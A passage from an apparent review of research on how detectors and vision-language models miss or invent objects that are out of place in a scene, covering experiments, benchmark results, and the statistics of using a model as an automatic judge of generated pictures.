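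People missed giant objects more often than normal-sized ones, even though the giant objects covered more of the picture. Detectability, measured by d′, fell from 2.09 for normal objects to 1.68 for giant ones. Even when people looked directly at the object, they missed 24% of the giant ones and 12% of the normal ones. The difference shrank towards the end of the experiment, presumably because people had learned to expect strange sizes.

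To separate an object's size relative to the scene from its size in the picture, Eckstein and colleagues enlarged the entire scene until the object was as large as the giant version, then cropped the picture. People found nearly all of these objects. A separate group named the giant objects on a plain grey background, and the difference in misses remained after the objects that were hard to name were excluded. People therefore missed the giant objects because they were too large for the scene.

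Three detectors of the time, Faster R-CNN, R-FCN and YOLO, gave giant objects no lower probabilities than normal-sized ones, which suggests that they didn't use relative size. Ignoring relative size can cause errors when another object resembles the target. In one photograph, Faster R-CNN labelled a computer keyboard near someone's hand "cell phone" with a probability of 0.5. The keyboard was about five times as large as the hand, so people would easily rule out a phone.

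An object's size relative to a hand could help a detector tell a phone from a keyboard. Suppose shape and position alone make the two equally likely, but this relative size is 1,000 times more common among keyboards than among phones. Taking size into account should then lower the probability of a phone from 0.5 to about 0.001. A detector that ignores relative size would leave it at 0.5. Ignoring size helps the detector find a giant toothbrush, but it also prevents the detector from rejecting "phone" when an object is too large to be a likely phone.

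The giant objects alone are weaker evidence than they seem, because enlarging an object gives a detector more pixels, which could hide a penalty for the wrong relative size. Eckstein and colleagues didn't report the detectors' results on the enlarged scenes that served as the control for people. The keyboard photograph independently supports their interpretation, but it was one of only five that they selected because Faster R-CNN had made such a mistake. The five photographs therefore show that the error occurs but can't be used to estimate how often.

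In the recorded talk *Visual Search*, Eckstein (2020) reported a similar result for YOLOv3. Shrinking an object lowered the detector's performance, but enlarging it did not. This drop doesn't establish that YOLOv3 uses relative size, because a smaller object also contains less detail. Eckstein suggested that detectors might ignore relative size because they analyse a scene in parts, or because they lack something more basic, such as feedback between layers. He noted that the first explanation doesn't easily fit YOLO, which processes the whole image, though at low resolution.

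### Repeats on newer detectors

These detectors are long outdated, but two newer studies repeat parts of the experiments. They suggest that an object's position still affects detection in some scenes, that enlarging an object still causes few problems, and that an unsuitable background still causes detectors to miss objects.

In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) tested four detectors that search for whatever a text prompt names. They used a diffusion model to draw objects into photographs of roads, which blends the edges better than pasting. For each selected scene, they generated 2,000 pictures with an object at a random place on the road. One of the detectors, Grounding DINO, found nearly every object in some areas and often missed objects in others. The misses still clustered when every object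 was a robot, so the type of object doesn't explain the clustering.

The locations of these blind spots varied with the scene, the detector and the prompt. The blind spots resemble the elephant that disappears at certain positions, but they don't show that a broken relation between object and scene caused the failures. All the objects stood on the road, and their contrast with it or the quality of the drawing might have varied with position.

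For *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov and colleagues moved, resized and rotated objects within their original photographs and filled the holes this left. They tested the detectors YOLO26, RF-DETR, D-FINE, Deformable DETR and Faster R-CNN. In the table, relative accuracy is average precision, a standard measure of detection, divided by its value on the original photographs. Both columns are averages over the five detectors, measured only on the changed object.

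| Change to the object | Relative accuracy | Change in missed objects |
|---|---|---|
| Moved | 0.94 | +16% |
| Enlarged | 1.05 | −9% |
| Shrunk | 0.81 | +106% |
| Rotated | 0.57 | +94% |

The paper's summary gives the change for moved objects as −16.4%, but its results for the individual detectors average +16.4%.

Moving an object usually lowered accuracy only slightly when it didn't overlap any other labelled object, which fits the large role of occlusion in the elephant experiment. Across all objects in these pictures, misses rose by only 2% to 8%, so a moved object rarely affected recognition of the others. Rotation caused the largest fall in accuracy, although an object can be tilted without breaking any of the five scene relations. If a change alters the object's own appearance, a fall in accuracy doesn't show that the model uses a relation.

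Enlarging an object slightly improved the accuracy of all five detectors, so the 2017 result still holds for detectors in use in 2026. The same doubt also remains, because Zlotnikov and colleagues didn't compare an enlarged object with an equally enlarged scene. Using Eckstein and colleagues' control on the detectors would isolate the relation:

effect of relative size = accuracy with the whole scene enlarged − accuracy with only the object enlarged

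If this is zero, the detectors don't use relative size. If it is positive, they do, and the extra pixels have been masking how much the wrong size hurts detection.

Zlotnikov and colleagues also placed objects on new backgrounds and ranked the backgrounds by the PMI-based score they had computed for each object and scene type. The table divides these combinations into five equal groups. For each group, it shows how often the detectors still produced any box that roughly fitted the object, even one with very low confidence, and the confidence they assigned to those boxes.

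| Fit between object and background | Change in objects with a box | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| Low | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| Middle | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| High | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| Highest | −9.9% | −0.6% |

Unsuitable backgrounds therefore mainly caused the detectors to produce no usable box. Lowering the confidence threshold recovered only some of the missed objects. A person checking the output for strange labels would overlook this failure, because a missed cow has no label.

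The edges left by pasting don't explain this pattern. Zlotnikov and colleagues repeated the test with five levels of blending, from raw cut-outs to heavily smoothed edges. The size of the losses changed, but the relation between fit and detection kept the same shape. In unedited photographs, too, accuracy was 23% to 35% lower for objects in the least fitting scenes than for those in the middle group. That comparison involves no pasting, but it doesn't control for other differences between the photographs, such as the size of the objects or how hidden they are.

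The losses in the best-fitting scenes are harder to explain. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn a narrow range of lighting, scale and arrangement for familiar scenes, and a pasted object can fall outside it. The losses were smaller in unedited photographs, at 6% to 14%. Crowding might also contribute to these, since a typical kitchen contains many cups and bottles that partly hide one another.

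Training can reduce a detector's reliance on context. Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained YOLO with about 11,000 additional pictures, roughly 9% of the training set, in which they changed the object or its background. Depending on the type of change, misses on unedited photographs fell by 9% to 21% and average precision rose by 1% to 3%. The retrained detectors also reported 22% to 36% more objects in total, so part of the improvement may come from their being more likely to report an object anywhere.

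## How vision-language models handle objects out of place

A misleading setting can make a vision-language model give the wrong answer to a direct question such as "Is there a cow in this picture?" The model may miss an object that doesn't suit the scene, or report an absent object that would suit it. A model used to judge generated pictures automatically could make both mistakes.

### Two errors with one cause

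In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) attribute both errors to a conflict between weak evidence from the object's own part of the picture and a strong expectation from the rest. Bayes' rule describes how an ideal observer would combine them:

odds that the object is present = odds given the scene × strength of the visual evidence

The strength of the evidence from one part of a picture is how many times more likely that part would be if the object were present than if it were absent.

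Suppose one living room in 1,000 contains grass. A sharp view of the blades might have a strength of 100,000, which raises the odds of grass to about 100:1. A blurred green patch might have a strength of only 100, which leaves the odds at about 1:10, so "no" is the best answer even if the room does have grass. Suppose also that four out of five pictures of baseball fields contain a ball. A ball is tiny, so failing to see one might only halve the odds that it is there, from 4:1 to 2:1. "Yes" is then still the best answer, even when the picture has no ball.

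An ideal observer would therefore make both errors and score badly on a test of such cases. As in the tests with transplanted objects, the picture must be clear enough to settle the question before such errors count as a sign that a model relies too much on context.

Li and colleagues built their questions from COCO photographs. To find objects that were present but unexpected, they split the labelled objects in each photograph by area into a larger half and a smaller half. They gave GPT-5 only the names of the larger objects and asked whether each smaller one would be there. The objects that GPT-5 did not expect became questions with the answer "yes". For questions with the answer "no", they used CLIP to find objects that matched a photograph well but were absent from it. In a manual check of 300 questions, the incongruity was strong in 169 and borderline in 125, and the other six questions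 were faulty.

### The same photograph with a different question

In a pilot study, Li and colleagues took 50 questions from POPE, an older benchmark of yes/no questions about objects. They kept each photograph and its correct answer but asked about a different object. For a photograph of a baseball field, they changed "Is there a baseball bat in the image?" to "Is there a vehicle in the image?". The correct answer to both is "yes".

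Four models had F1 scores between 96 and 100 on the original questions but only about 58 to 61 on the new ones. The F1 score combines precision and recall. Here it is the average of the scores for "yes" and "no" answers, so guessing gives about 50.

The questions in each pair used the same photograph but were about different objects. A vehicle at the edge of a baseball field may be smaller or harder to see than the bat. In another pair, the new question is about a sheep, but the picture shows a cow, so a model could wrongly answer "yes" because the animals look alike. The tests with transplanted objects instead keep the object and change the setting.

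The original questions were also unusually easy. The same four models score only 87 to 89 on POPE as a whole. Some of the pilot's figures can't be right. InternVL3's F1 score of 58.00 is higher than both its precision (56.16) and its recall (56.00), but F1 must lie between the two. GPT-5's recall of 60.32% is impossible with 25 questions of each kind, even averaged over four prompts. These errors are small compared with the drop, but the pilot is too rough to measure how much context matters.

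### Misses and false reports in the full benchmark

The drop is much smaller on the full benchmark, which has 1,000 questions of each kind. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 79.6, GPT-5 78.6, InternVL3-9B 76.9 and Janus-Pro-7B 74.8, which is 8 to 12 points below their scores on POPE.

In a further experiment, Li and colleagues measured the two errors separately, comparing their selected objects with randomly chosen ones. In the table, a miss is a "no" about an object that is present, and a false report is a "yes" about one that is absent. Grounding DINO is a detector, and the other models are vision-language models.

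| Model | Misses, random objects | Misses, unexpected objects | False reports, random objects | False reports, expected objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18.5% | 28.1% | 3.9% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 17.1% | 25.7% | 2.9% | 16.1% |
| InternVL3-9B | 19.1% | 31.2% | 2.2% | 18.3% |
| Emu3-Chat | 32.8% | 51.3% | 2.7% | 18.8% |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro | 4.5% | 8.4% | 14.5% | 47.0% |

The four vision-language models miss unexpected objects more often than they report absent ones, but they would miss many of these objects in any setting. Testing the models on unexpected objects raised their misses by about half, while asking about absent objects that would be expected in the scene made false reports four to eight times as common. Some of the increase in false reports may come from look-alikes, because CLIP can favour "sheep" for an image that contains a cow but no sheep.

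Models also differ in how readily they answer "yes". On the full benchmark, Janus-Pro-7B missed 18% of the objects and falsely reported 31%, while GLM-4v-9B missed 62% and falsely reported 8%. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision answered "no" every time.

GPT-5's recall is about 17 points lower on the benchmark than on POPE, and the difference in object sizes accounts for about 3 of those points. Small objects make up 44.8% of the benchmark but only 27.6% of POPE. If GPT-5 kept its POPE recall for small, medium and large objects but faced the benchmark's mix of sizes, its overall recall would fall from about 88% to 85%. It actually fell to 71%. This is a rough check, and objects within each size group may still differ in how visible they are.

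Li and colleagues also classified errors that three models made with every wording of the question. Questions that depend on expectations about the whole scene caused the most errors, about half of the total, but they also make up about half of the benchmark. They therefore don't seem especially hard, although Li and colleagues conclude that they are the hardest for models. Incomplete sets, such as a knife and fork without a spoon, may be harder, since they make up about 11% of the questions and 19% of the errors, but only 28 errors were of this kind, which is weak evidence at most.

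### Did training on such questions help?

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 similar questions about other photographs. For each question, the model produced eight answers, and each answer earned one point for being correct and one for using the required format. Training then made the answers with above-average scores more likely.

The F1 score rose from 79.6 to 82.8. False reports fell by a third, from 15.3% to 10.2%, but misses fell only from 25.5% to 24.1%. The training therefore mostly reduced reports of expected objects that are absent. On 200 questions from AMBER, a benchmark about objects, attributes and relations, the score rose from 87.5 to 90.5. On 200 questions about illusions and figures from HallusionBench, the score barely changed.

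The experiment had no comparison model trained on 600 ordinary questions, so practice with yes/no questions might have produced some of the improvement even without incongruent objects.

### When the setting helps and when it misleads

Objects can also fit their setting to varying degrees. Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025), in *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, started with 1,862 photographs, each with a box marking one object, such as a laptop in an office. They used an image generator to replace the marked object with others of similar real-world size. Each replacement's fit with the scene was rated high, medium or low, based on how closely the names of the object and scene are related in a language database. As a control, they replaced the object with another of the same kind, such as a different laptop. Six vision-language models then named the object in the box.

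Accuracy was about 80% for the original objects and for replacements of the same kind. It was about 50% for other replacements that fit the scene well and about 40% for those with a medium or low fit. A weaker fit therefore lowered accuracy by about 10 points. Fit can't explain the larger drop, from 80% to 50%, because all the objects in that comparison suit their scenes. Other possible causes include that the new objects may be less familiar or have names that the models rarely use.

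Merlo and colleagues then added noise to the object, to its surroundings or to the whole picture. Noise in the surroundings raised naming accuracy for almost every kind of object, including the originals, perhaps because it made the marked object stand out. Moderate noise worked best for most objects, but accuracy for objects with a low fit to their setting kept rising up to the strongest noise.

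Moderate noise on the object lowered accuracy to about 50% for the original objects and replacements of the same kind, and to nearly zero for all the others. Under the strongest noise, the models named the original objects better when the surroundings were clear than when noise covered the whole picture, apparently because they could guess a laptop from the office around it. When the object fit the scene poorly and the noise was moderate, the models did worse with clear surroundings than with noise over the whole picture.

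Merlo and colleagues conclude that context helps models with objects that fit the scene and distracts them from objects that don't. The help is clearest when the object is almost invisible, as Bayes' rule predicts. But this help is the least useful for finding misplaced objects, because the model would name the expected object, such as a laptop, whatever was under the noise.

### Taking the background away

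An earlier study, *Probing Conceptual Understanding of Large Visual-Language Models* (Schiappa, Abdullah and colleagues, 2023), seems to contradict this. Schiappa and colleagues tested CLIP and nine other types of model that match pictures with text. They kept the labelled objects in 31,745 photographs and replaced everything else with black, grey, noise or a random scene. Average precision was 69.8 for the untouched photographs, 71.0 with a grey background, 68.1 with noise and 67.9 with a random scene. Because a random scene was hardly worse than noise, they conclude that the models make little use of backgrounds.

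They also removed all but one of the objects, and accuracy rose from 57.1% to 64.0% with a grey background and from 49.1% to 56.1% with a random scene. According to the main text, they started from the original photograph, but according to the supplement, they had already replaced its background. The supplement is probably right, since the starting accuracy depends on the type of background. If so, a random scene lowered accuracy by 8 points compared with grey and by 5 compared with noise (54.5% at the start). That would be some evidence that the models do respond to an unrelated setting.

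Removing a background can make an object harder to recognise by taking away helpful clues, or easier by taking away clutter, so an average effect near zero doesn't show that the models ignore context. Schiappa and colleagues also found that large objects with a usual place, such as ovens and sinks, were among the hardest to recognise without their surroundings. Their test with single objects used only objects large enough to see well, for which context should matter least.

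In the 2026 study of single objects, Vilas and colleagues also compared full photographs with objects on a grey background. Removing the background raised LLaVA 1.5's accuracy at naming objects from 62% to 71%, but lowered InternVL3.5's from 91% to 76%.

The test format could explain part of this contrast. Each question offered eight names, and the seven wrong ones were typical of seven other scenes. A model that recognised a kitchen could rule out the bed and the tree without finding the right object. Both models recognised the full scenes at least 96% of the time, so both could have used this clue, but InternVL3.5 may have used it more. Nothing marked the object in the full photograph, so LLaVA 1.5 may also have had trouble finding it.

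### Scene information inside the networks

Vilas and colleagues mainly asked how much a model can infer about a scene from one object. When the models chose among eight scenes, many of their wrong answers were other scenes in which the object occurs. Counting these answers as correct raised accuracy from below 60% to about 85% for both models. The models distinguished indoor from outdoor objects with 93.8% and 85.0% accuracy.

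When the models misnamed the object, they still chose the right scene 41.8% and 31.0% of the time, well above chance. A model may therefore associate an object with kitchens without being able to name it.

Vilas and colleagues compared the networks' activations at the object's position with and without the background. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for activations that point in the same direction, was 0.57 in LLaVA 1.5 and 0.68 in InternVL3.5. The background therefore changes how both networks represent the object. The networks were more likely to answer correctly when the object's representation was more stable, even after a correction for object size. This correlation doesn't show that stability causes the better answers.

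They also translated the activations at each position into scores for words in the model's vocabulary. The score for the correct scene, such as "kitchen", helped predict whether the model would answer correctly. The AUC for this prediction was 0.67 for LLaVA 1.5 and 0.63 for InternVL3.5 in the first layer, and it peaked at about 0.8 in later layers. Information about whether the scene was indoors or outdoors appeared later in InternVL3.5, and in LLaVA 1.5 it predicted the answers only in the last few layers.

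These networks therefore contain information about where an object belongs. To detect a misplaced object, a model must also compare this information with the scene. Merlo and colleagues found a possible sign of such a comparison in a small model, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B. It gave more attention to objects that fitted their scene poorly, even when it misnamed them. It did the same with photographs of objects that people had physically placed in the scene, so traces of image editing can't be the whole explanation. But this extra attention doesn't mean the model can report that an object is out of place.

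### Recognising that something is wrong

*Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested models on generated pictures that deliberately break expectations, such as one of a wooden boat in a bathroom. GPT-4.1 wrote the descriptions and questions, and the image generator FLUX.1-dev made the pictures. Five people then corrected the questions and removed pictures that didn't match their descriptions.

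The resulting benchmark, ContraSense, has 4,698 questions, six for each of 783 pictures. The questions cover the objects' identity, colour, number and spatial relation, whether an object is counterintuitive, and which description matches the anomaly. A model gets credit for a picture only if it answers all six correctly. The table covers four of the eight models and gives the percentage of pictures each got credit for.

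| Type of picture | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-NeXT-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object in the wrong setting | 62.3 | 55.3 | 57.5 | 42.5 |
| Wrong relative size | 62.2 | 52.1 | 50.6 | 34.8 |
| Physically impossible | 61.6 | 50.7 | 54.7 | 35.6 |
| Odd attribute, such as colour | 58.9 | 52.1 | 52.1 | 38.1 |
| Wrong function or state | 45.5 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 32.7 |
| Ordinary picture | 86.1 | 85.4 | 92.0 | 79.2 |

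All eight models did best on objects in the wrong setting. Lin and colleagues suggest that a clash between object and scene is more explicit than an odd colour or a broken law of physics. The advantage is often slight, though. GPT-4.1's scores for wrong setting and wrong size differ by less than a single picture would change them. It does clearly worse only on pictures with a wrong function or state, such as a burning ice cube.

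The scores also don't measure how often a model notices the violation, because a mistake about colour or number counts just as much. The separate questions are more informative. Lin and colleagues selected ones whose answers contradict common associations. GPT-4.1 chose the right description of the anomaly 71.6% of the time, but was right only 30.9% of the time about whether an object was counterintuitive. Guessing among the five options would give 20%. The four open models scored 20% to 33% on the descriptions. The two types of question use different examples, but GPT-4.1's results suggest that a model may recognise a correct description of an anomaly more easily than it can decide whether there is one.

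People answered all six questions correctly for 96% of the unusual pictures, so most of the questions must be answerable from the images. The comparison with ordinary pictures is less reliable because a question about an object's function replaced the one about the anomaly. Models answered the function question correctly about 95% of the time even when given noise instead of the picture, so some of the gap between ordinary and unusual pictures may come from an easier question.

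### Models, tasks or measures?

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies gave the models different tasks.

| Study | Task | Apparent effect of context |
|---|---|---|
| Schiappa and colleagues | Match labels to visible objects | Small on average |
| Li and colleagues | Decide whether an object is present | Large, especially for expected objects that are absent |
| Merlo and colleagues | Name a marked object | Moderate for clear objects, larger for obscured ones |
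| Vilas and colleagues | Choose an object's name from eight | Opposite in two models |
| Lin and colleagues | Answer six questions about an unusual picture | Not separated from other difficulties |

Comparisons within a single study give the best evidence that the task matters, because the models stay the same. GPT-5 falsely reported seeing 3.9% of absent objects chosen at random, but 15.6% of absent objects that would be expected in the scene. The models that Merlo and colleagues tested failed moderately on objects that fit the scene poorly, and almost completely once noise partly hid those objects. Schiappa and colleagues tested neither plausible absent objects nor blurred ones, so they left out the conditions in which context misleads models most.

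Average accuracy can also hide the background's effect. Suppose that, for every 100 objects, removing the background makes a model recognise 10 it had missed and miss 10 it had recognised. Average accuracy stays the same, even though 20 answers changed. Counting the gains and losses separately would reveal this.

Differences between older and newer models are harder to assess because none of these studies ran both kinds on the same test. The older models match pictures with labels, while the newer ones contain large language models, which may lead them to associate objects more strongly with their usual settings. A direct comparison would show CLIP and a recent vision-language model the same objects in usual, unusual and blank settings, at several levels of blur. The possible answers would include plausible objects that aren't in the picture.

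### What a judge is likely to miss or invent

A vision-language model that evaluates generated pictures should do best with a large, clear object in an obviously wrong setting, such as a boat that fills a bathroom. Even so, GPT-5 missed about 16% of the large objects in Li and colleagues' benchmark. Models are more likely to miss small or partly hidden objects, such as a tuft of grass behind a sofa. They may also mistake a misplaced object for one that suits the room, such as a blurry lawn for a green rug, and so report no error.

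A vision-language model acting as a judge will mostly invent objects that suit the scene, which makes omissions hard to detect. It might report a door on a house that has none, or a spoon beside a knife and fork when there is no spoon. Because invented objects usually fit, they are less likely to cause false alarms about misplaced objects. The conclusion about false alarms is less certain, because none of these studies measured how often a model claims that an ordinary picture contains a misplaced object.

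Even a low rate of false reports matters when the error is rare. Suppose a generator puts grass in 200 of 10,000 living rooms, and a judge answers "Is there grass in this picture?" for each one. With GPT-5's error rates from the table, 28.1% for misses and 3.9% for false reports about random objects, the judge would find about 144 of the 200 rooms and wrongly flag about 380 others. Nearly three quarters of the flagged pictures would contain no grass, and the generator would appear to make the error in 5.2% of pictures instead of 2%.

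The overall rate can be corrected if the judge's own error rates are known:

true rate = (reported rate − false report rate) / (1 − miss rate − false report rate)

In the example, this gives (0.052 − 0.039) / (1 − 0.281 − 0.039), or about 2%. But if the false report rate were 2.9%, this calculation would underestimate the rate of grass by about one and a half percentage points, almost as much as the true rate in the example. Researchers therefore need to measure both error rates on pictures that people have checked, preferably from the same generator and with the same kind of object. Newer judges may do better than GPT-5, but researchers need to check them in the same way.

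A judge might also make fewer errors if it first named a doubtful object from a close-up, then decided whether that object belongs in the full scene. Merlo and colleagues' results suggest that hiding the surroundings would help with objects that don't fit the scene. It could also make naming worse, as it did for InternVL3.5, so the judge should see the close-up in addition to the full picture. If it names the object differently in the two views, a person can look at the picture. TerraVis, the checklist method described earlier, could include this step before its question about objects that don't suit the scene.

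## Searching many objects and settings systematically

Well-known failures, such as an elephant in a living room or a cow on a beach, were found because somebody thought to try them. These examples don't show how many other combinations fail, or whether an untested one is worse. To find out, an experimenter can make a grid with a row for each object and a column for each setting, then test every combination, including those that seem unlikely to cause errors.

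### Drawing up the grid

A survey of this kind takes four steps:

1. List the objects and settings. The list should include surfaces and parts of buildings, such as grass and doors, as well as movable objects.
2. Estimate from real photographs how often each object appears in each setting.
3. Test all cells with the same procedure and the same number of pictures.
4. Rank the cells by how far the result departs from the expected one.

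For the second step, the table compiled by Zlotnikov and colleagues has 29,200 cells, based on 4.6 million detections. It shows how strongly each object is associated with each type of scene, but not where in the scene the object belongs. In *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context*, Yang, Jordan and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which of 80 kinds of object had originally occupied a marked box. Predictions based on how often objects appear together were right 1.5% of the time, barely better than guessing (1.25%). A trained network that used the picture itself was right 16.3% of the time. The size and shape of the box may have helped the network, but the gap suggests that neighbouring objects alone are a poor guide to what belongs at a particular spot.

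For a generator, the ranking can use the log-ratio between generated and real pictures, as with joint concept statistics, with a small correction for zero counts:

departure = log₂ [ (g + ½) / (G + 1) ] − log₂ [ (r + ½) / (R + 1) ]

Here, g of the G generated pictures and r of the R real ones contain the object. If 6 of 300 generated living rooms have a lawn and none of 5,000 real ones do, the departure is 7.8. If only 1 of the 300 had a lawn, the departure would still be 5.6, so one counting mistake can move a harmless cell close to the top of the ranking.

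### An eight-by-eight example

Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, tested image classifiers on every pairing of eight kinds of animal and vehicle with eight kinds of background. Li cut the objects out of photographs and pasted them onto the backgrounds, making 100 pictures for each pairing. The table shows four of the eight rows of results. Each entry is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same objects on plain grey, averaged over 20 classifiers.

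| | Sky | Tree | Concrete wall | Grass | Snow | Sea | Building | Clouds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | −5.5 | −39.4 | −26.9 | −44.1 | −30.2 | −36.5 | −51.3 | −4.2 |
| Truck | −0.5 | −2.3 | −14.8 | −18.9 | −10.9 | −21.4 | −6.5 | −1.3 |
| Cat | −6.2 | −14.1 | −2.0 | −23.9 | −20.3 | −23.7 | −13.5 | −8.0 |
| Dog | −0.4 | −0.1 | −1.6 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.4 | −2.1 | +0.2 |

Some objects are hard to recognise on most backgrounds, and some backgrounds make most objects harder to recognise. Subtracting both tendencies leaves the part that belongs to the combination:

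departure = cell − row average − column average + average of the whole grid

For an aeroplane on a building, this gives −51.3 + 29.8 + 14.3 − 10.9, or about −18 points. For an aeroplane on clouds, it gives +19. The network looks like it is using a context shortcut for aeroplanes, because accuracy stays high only where they usually fly. Clutter could also lower accuracy by hiding a thin aircraft, but snow and sea are often fairly smooth and still lower it by 30 points or more.

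The hardest combination of object and setting isn't the least likely one. In COCO, the collection that Li used, buildings appear in 37% of the aeroplane photographs, while the sea appears in only 2% of the truck photographs. A survey therefore needs to rank combinations both by difficulty and by how unusual they are.

The worst cells in a grid also tend to look worse than they are, because they rank worst partly by chance. Li measured this effect for whole assignments, in which each object gets a different background. Li picked the assignment on which 20 classifiers did worst, out of all 40,320 possible, and then tested it on other classifiers. On the original photographs, their accuracy was 7.4 points lower than on random assignments. The lower confidence limit was 5.2 points, but it fell to 1.3 once Li allowed for having searched all the assignments. Much better evidence came from 1,600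 new photographs, on which the drop was 6.6 points with a lower limit of 4.2. Most of the drop came from a few cells, especially aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea.

*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) builds a grid by pairing each of 33 object classes with the same set of generated backgrounds. *Stranger Things* (2026) keeps the object constant and changes the objects around it, for example by putting a cow next to a toilet or a microwave.

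*How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) allows about 14 million combinations and reports that recognition declines steadily as the object and background become less related. Zlotnikov and colleagues found that detectors did best when the fit between object and background was moderate. The two studies tested different tasks and measured fit differently, one by similarity in classifiers' representations and the other by co-occurrence, so the order of the cells may depend on how fit is measured.

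### Producing the test pictures automatically

A grid made from cut-outs can show each object only from the angles at which somebody photographed it. In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) avoided this limit by rendering 3D objects in realistic surroundings, with separate controls for position, angle, size and background. They tested an older classifier, ResNet-18, on 16 objects in 20 settings. Its average accuracy on a grey pier was a fifth of its average accuracy in a factory yard. Varying two controls together exposed failures that varying either one alone would have missed. For example, the classifier usually recognised an orange at double size, but not when the enlarged orange was in one sunlit mountain landscape.

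Leclerc and colleagues then placed a coffee mug in 408 settings. The classifier was most accurate with skies, fields and mountains, and least accurate indoors and in cities, where mugs are common. They attribute this to clutter, because accuracy fell as the number of edges in the background rose. Ranking the settings by raw accuracy would therefore have listed many ordinary indoor scenes as gaps. When they rebuilt some of the rendered scenes in a real room, the classifier was either right on both versions or wrong on both 85% of the time.

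Editing photographs through language needs no 3D models. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) used one model to caption a photograph, a language model to change one aspect of the caption, and a diffusion model to redraw the photograph to match. The edits changed the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the style of the picture, but were meant to preserve the labelled object. The accuracy of four recognition models fell by 4.2 to 8.0 points, and changes of background affected their confidence most.

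Some of this drop may come from edits that damaged the labelled object. In a sample of 50 edited pictures, people found the original label still plausible 95% of the time. If the other 5% all counted as errors, a model with 85% accuracy would lose about 4 points even if it ignored context. ConvNeXt, the least affected of the four models, lost about that much in total.

Yang and colleagues produced 97,722 test pictures by replacing one object in each photograph with a random kind of object. If a detector didn't find the new object, they tried again, and they discarded the photograph after three failed attempts. In a sample that people checked, the detector had missed about a third of the successful replacements. Detectors miss objects more often in settings where the objects don't belong, so this filter may have removed some of the most informative pictures. Yang and colleagues also found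 that newer image generators, such as FLUX and Qwen-Image, were less able to draw objects that didn't fit the scene, so better generators may leave more cells of the grid empty.

### How many pictures each cell needs

If a fault occurs in a fraction p of pictures, the probability that n pictures all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a fault in 1% of pictures, the probability that 300 pictures all lack it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A 95% chance of seeing at least one example takes about 3/p pictures. A grid of 50 objects and 20 settings has 1,000 cells, so at 300 pictures per cell it needs about 300,000 pictures. If every cell had a 1% fault rate, about 50 cells would still appear faultless.

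Some tests of generators need far fewer pictures because their prompts name only the setting, such as "a living room". The same 300 pictures can then be checked for all 50 objects, so the whole grid takes 6,000 pictures, although it still takes 300,000 judgements. Prompts that name both the object and the setting need separate pictures for every cell.

*FailureAtlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated search on a larger scale. The search combined 758 things with 437 attributes, such as colours and materials, and generated 25 pictures for each combination tested. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, it required about 11 million pictures and reported 247,430 failing combinations. A combination failed if fewer than 80% of the judge's answers matched the prompt. This method finds frequent failures, but a fault that occurs in 1% of pictures would be absent from all 25 pictures 78%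 of the time.

Two shortcuts made the search feasible. If the generator couldn't draw a dog, the search skipped "jumping dog" and every other extension of "dog". A small network learned to predict which combinations would fail, which roughly doubled the speed of finding failures. Both ideas suit a grid of objects and settings. If a generator can't draw a door anywhere, the survey can skip the row for doors. Chen and colleagues removed implausible combinations before they started, but a search for misplaced objects has to keep those combinations.

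### A cheap first pass, then people

An automatic judge makes large grids affordable, but false flags can outnumber real ones when faults are rare, as in the earlier example of indoor lawns. Suppose 1% of 300,000 pictures are faulty, and a judge catches 80% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of sound pictures:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty pictures | 2,400 | 600 |
| Sound pictures | 14,850 | 282,150 |

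Only about 14% of the flags (2,400 of 17,250) are real. The assumed false-alarm rate of 5% may also be too low. Yang and colleagues trained three small vision-language models to judge size, location and co-occurrence, then tested them on 2,000 unedited photographs, assuming that every object in them belonged. The models wrongly flagged 16.8%, 8.6% and 13.0% of the objects. At those rates, only about 5% to 9% of the flags from a judge that catches 80% of faults would be real.

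High agreement with people doesn't rule this out. Yang and colleagues also had three large models label their edited pictures and kept only unanimous verdicts, which matched human judgements 95.1% of the time. But the models labelled 70% of the pictures in that check as out of context. When so many pictures contain misplaced objects, a judge can be right about most of the pictures it flags even if it also flags many whose objects belong there.

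The correction for a judge's error rates used in that example can't replace human review here. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both credit it to Rogan and Gladen. If the experimenter measures a false-flag rate of 5% on 200 sound pictures, that rate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. The correction divides this error by 0.8 − 0.05, the judge's detection rate minus its false-flag rate. The resulting error in the corrected fault rate is about 2 points, twice as large as a fault rate of 1%. Reducing it to 0.2 points would take about 20,000 sound pictures.

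It is cheaper to look first for cells with frequent faults and have people check the flags. Because the judge misses some faults, the number of pictures per cell becomes

n ≈ 3 / (fault rate × share of faults the judge catches)

For a fault rate of 5%, this is 3 / (0.05 × 0.8), or 75 pictures. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 cells have such faults and the others have none. A plan in two stages would work as follows:

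| Stage | Pictures | What people check | Time at 10 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass over 1,000 cells | 75,000 | About 3,800 flags | 11 hours |
| New pictures for about 19 cells with a confirmed fault | 5,700 | All of them | 16 hours |

Checking all 300,000 pictures by eye would take more than 800 hours. The second stage uses new pictures because the selected cells tend to look worse than they are. If all 1,000 cells had a true fault rate of 1%, each would be expected to show three faults in 300 pictures, but the worst would typically show about ten.

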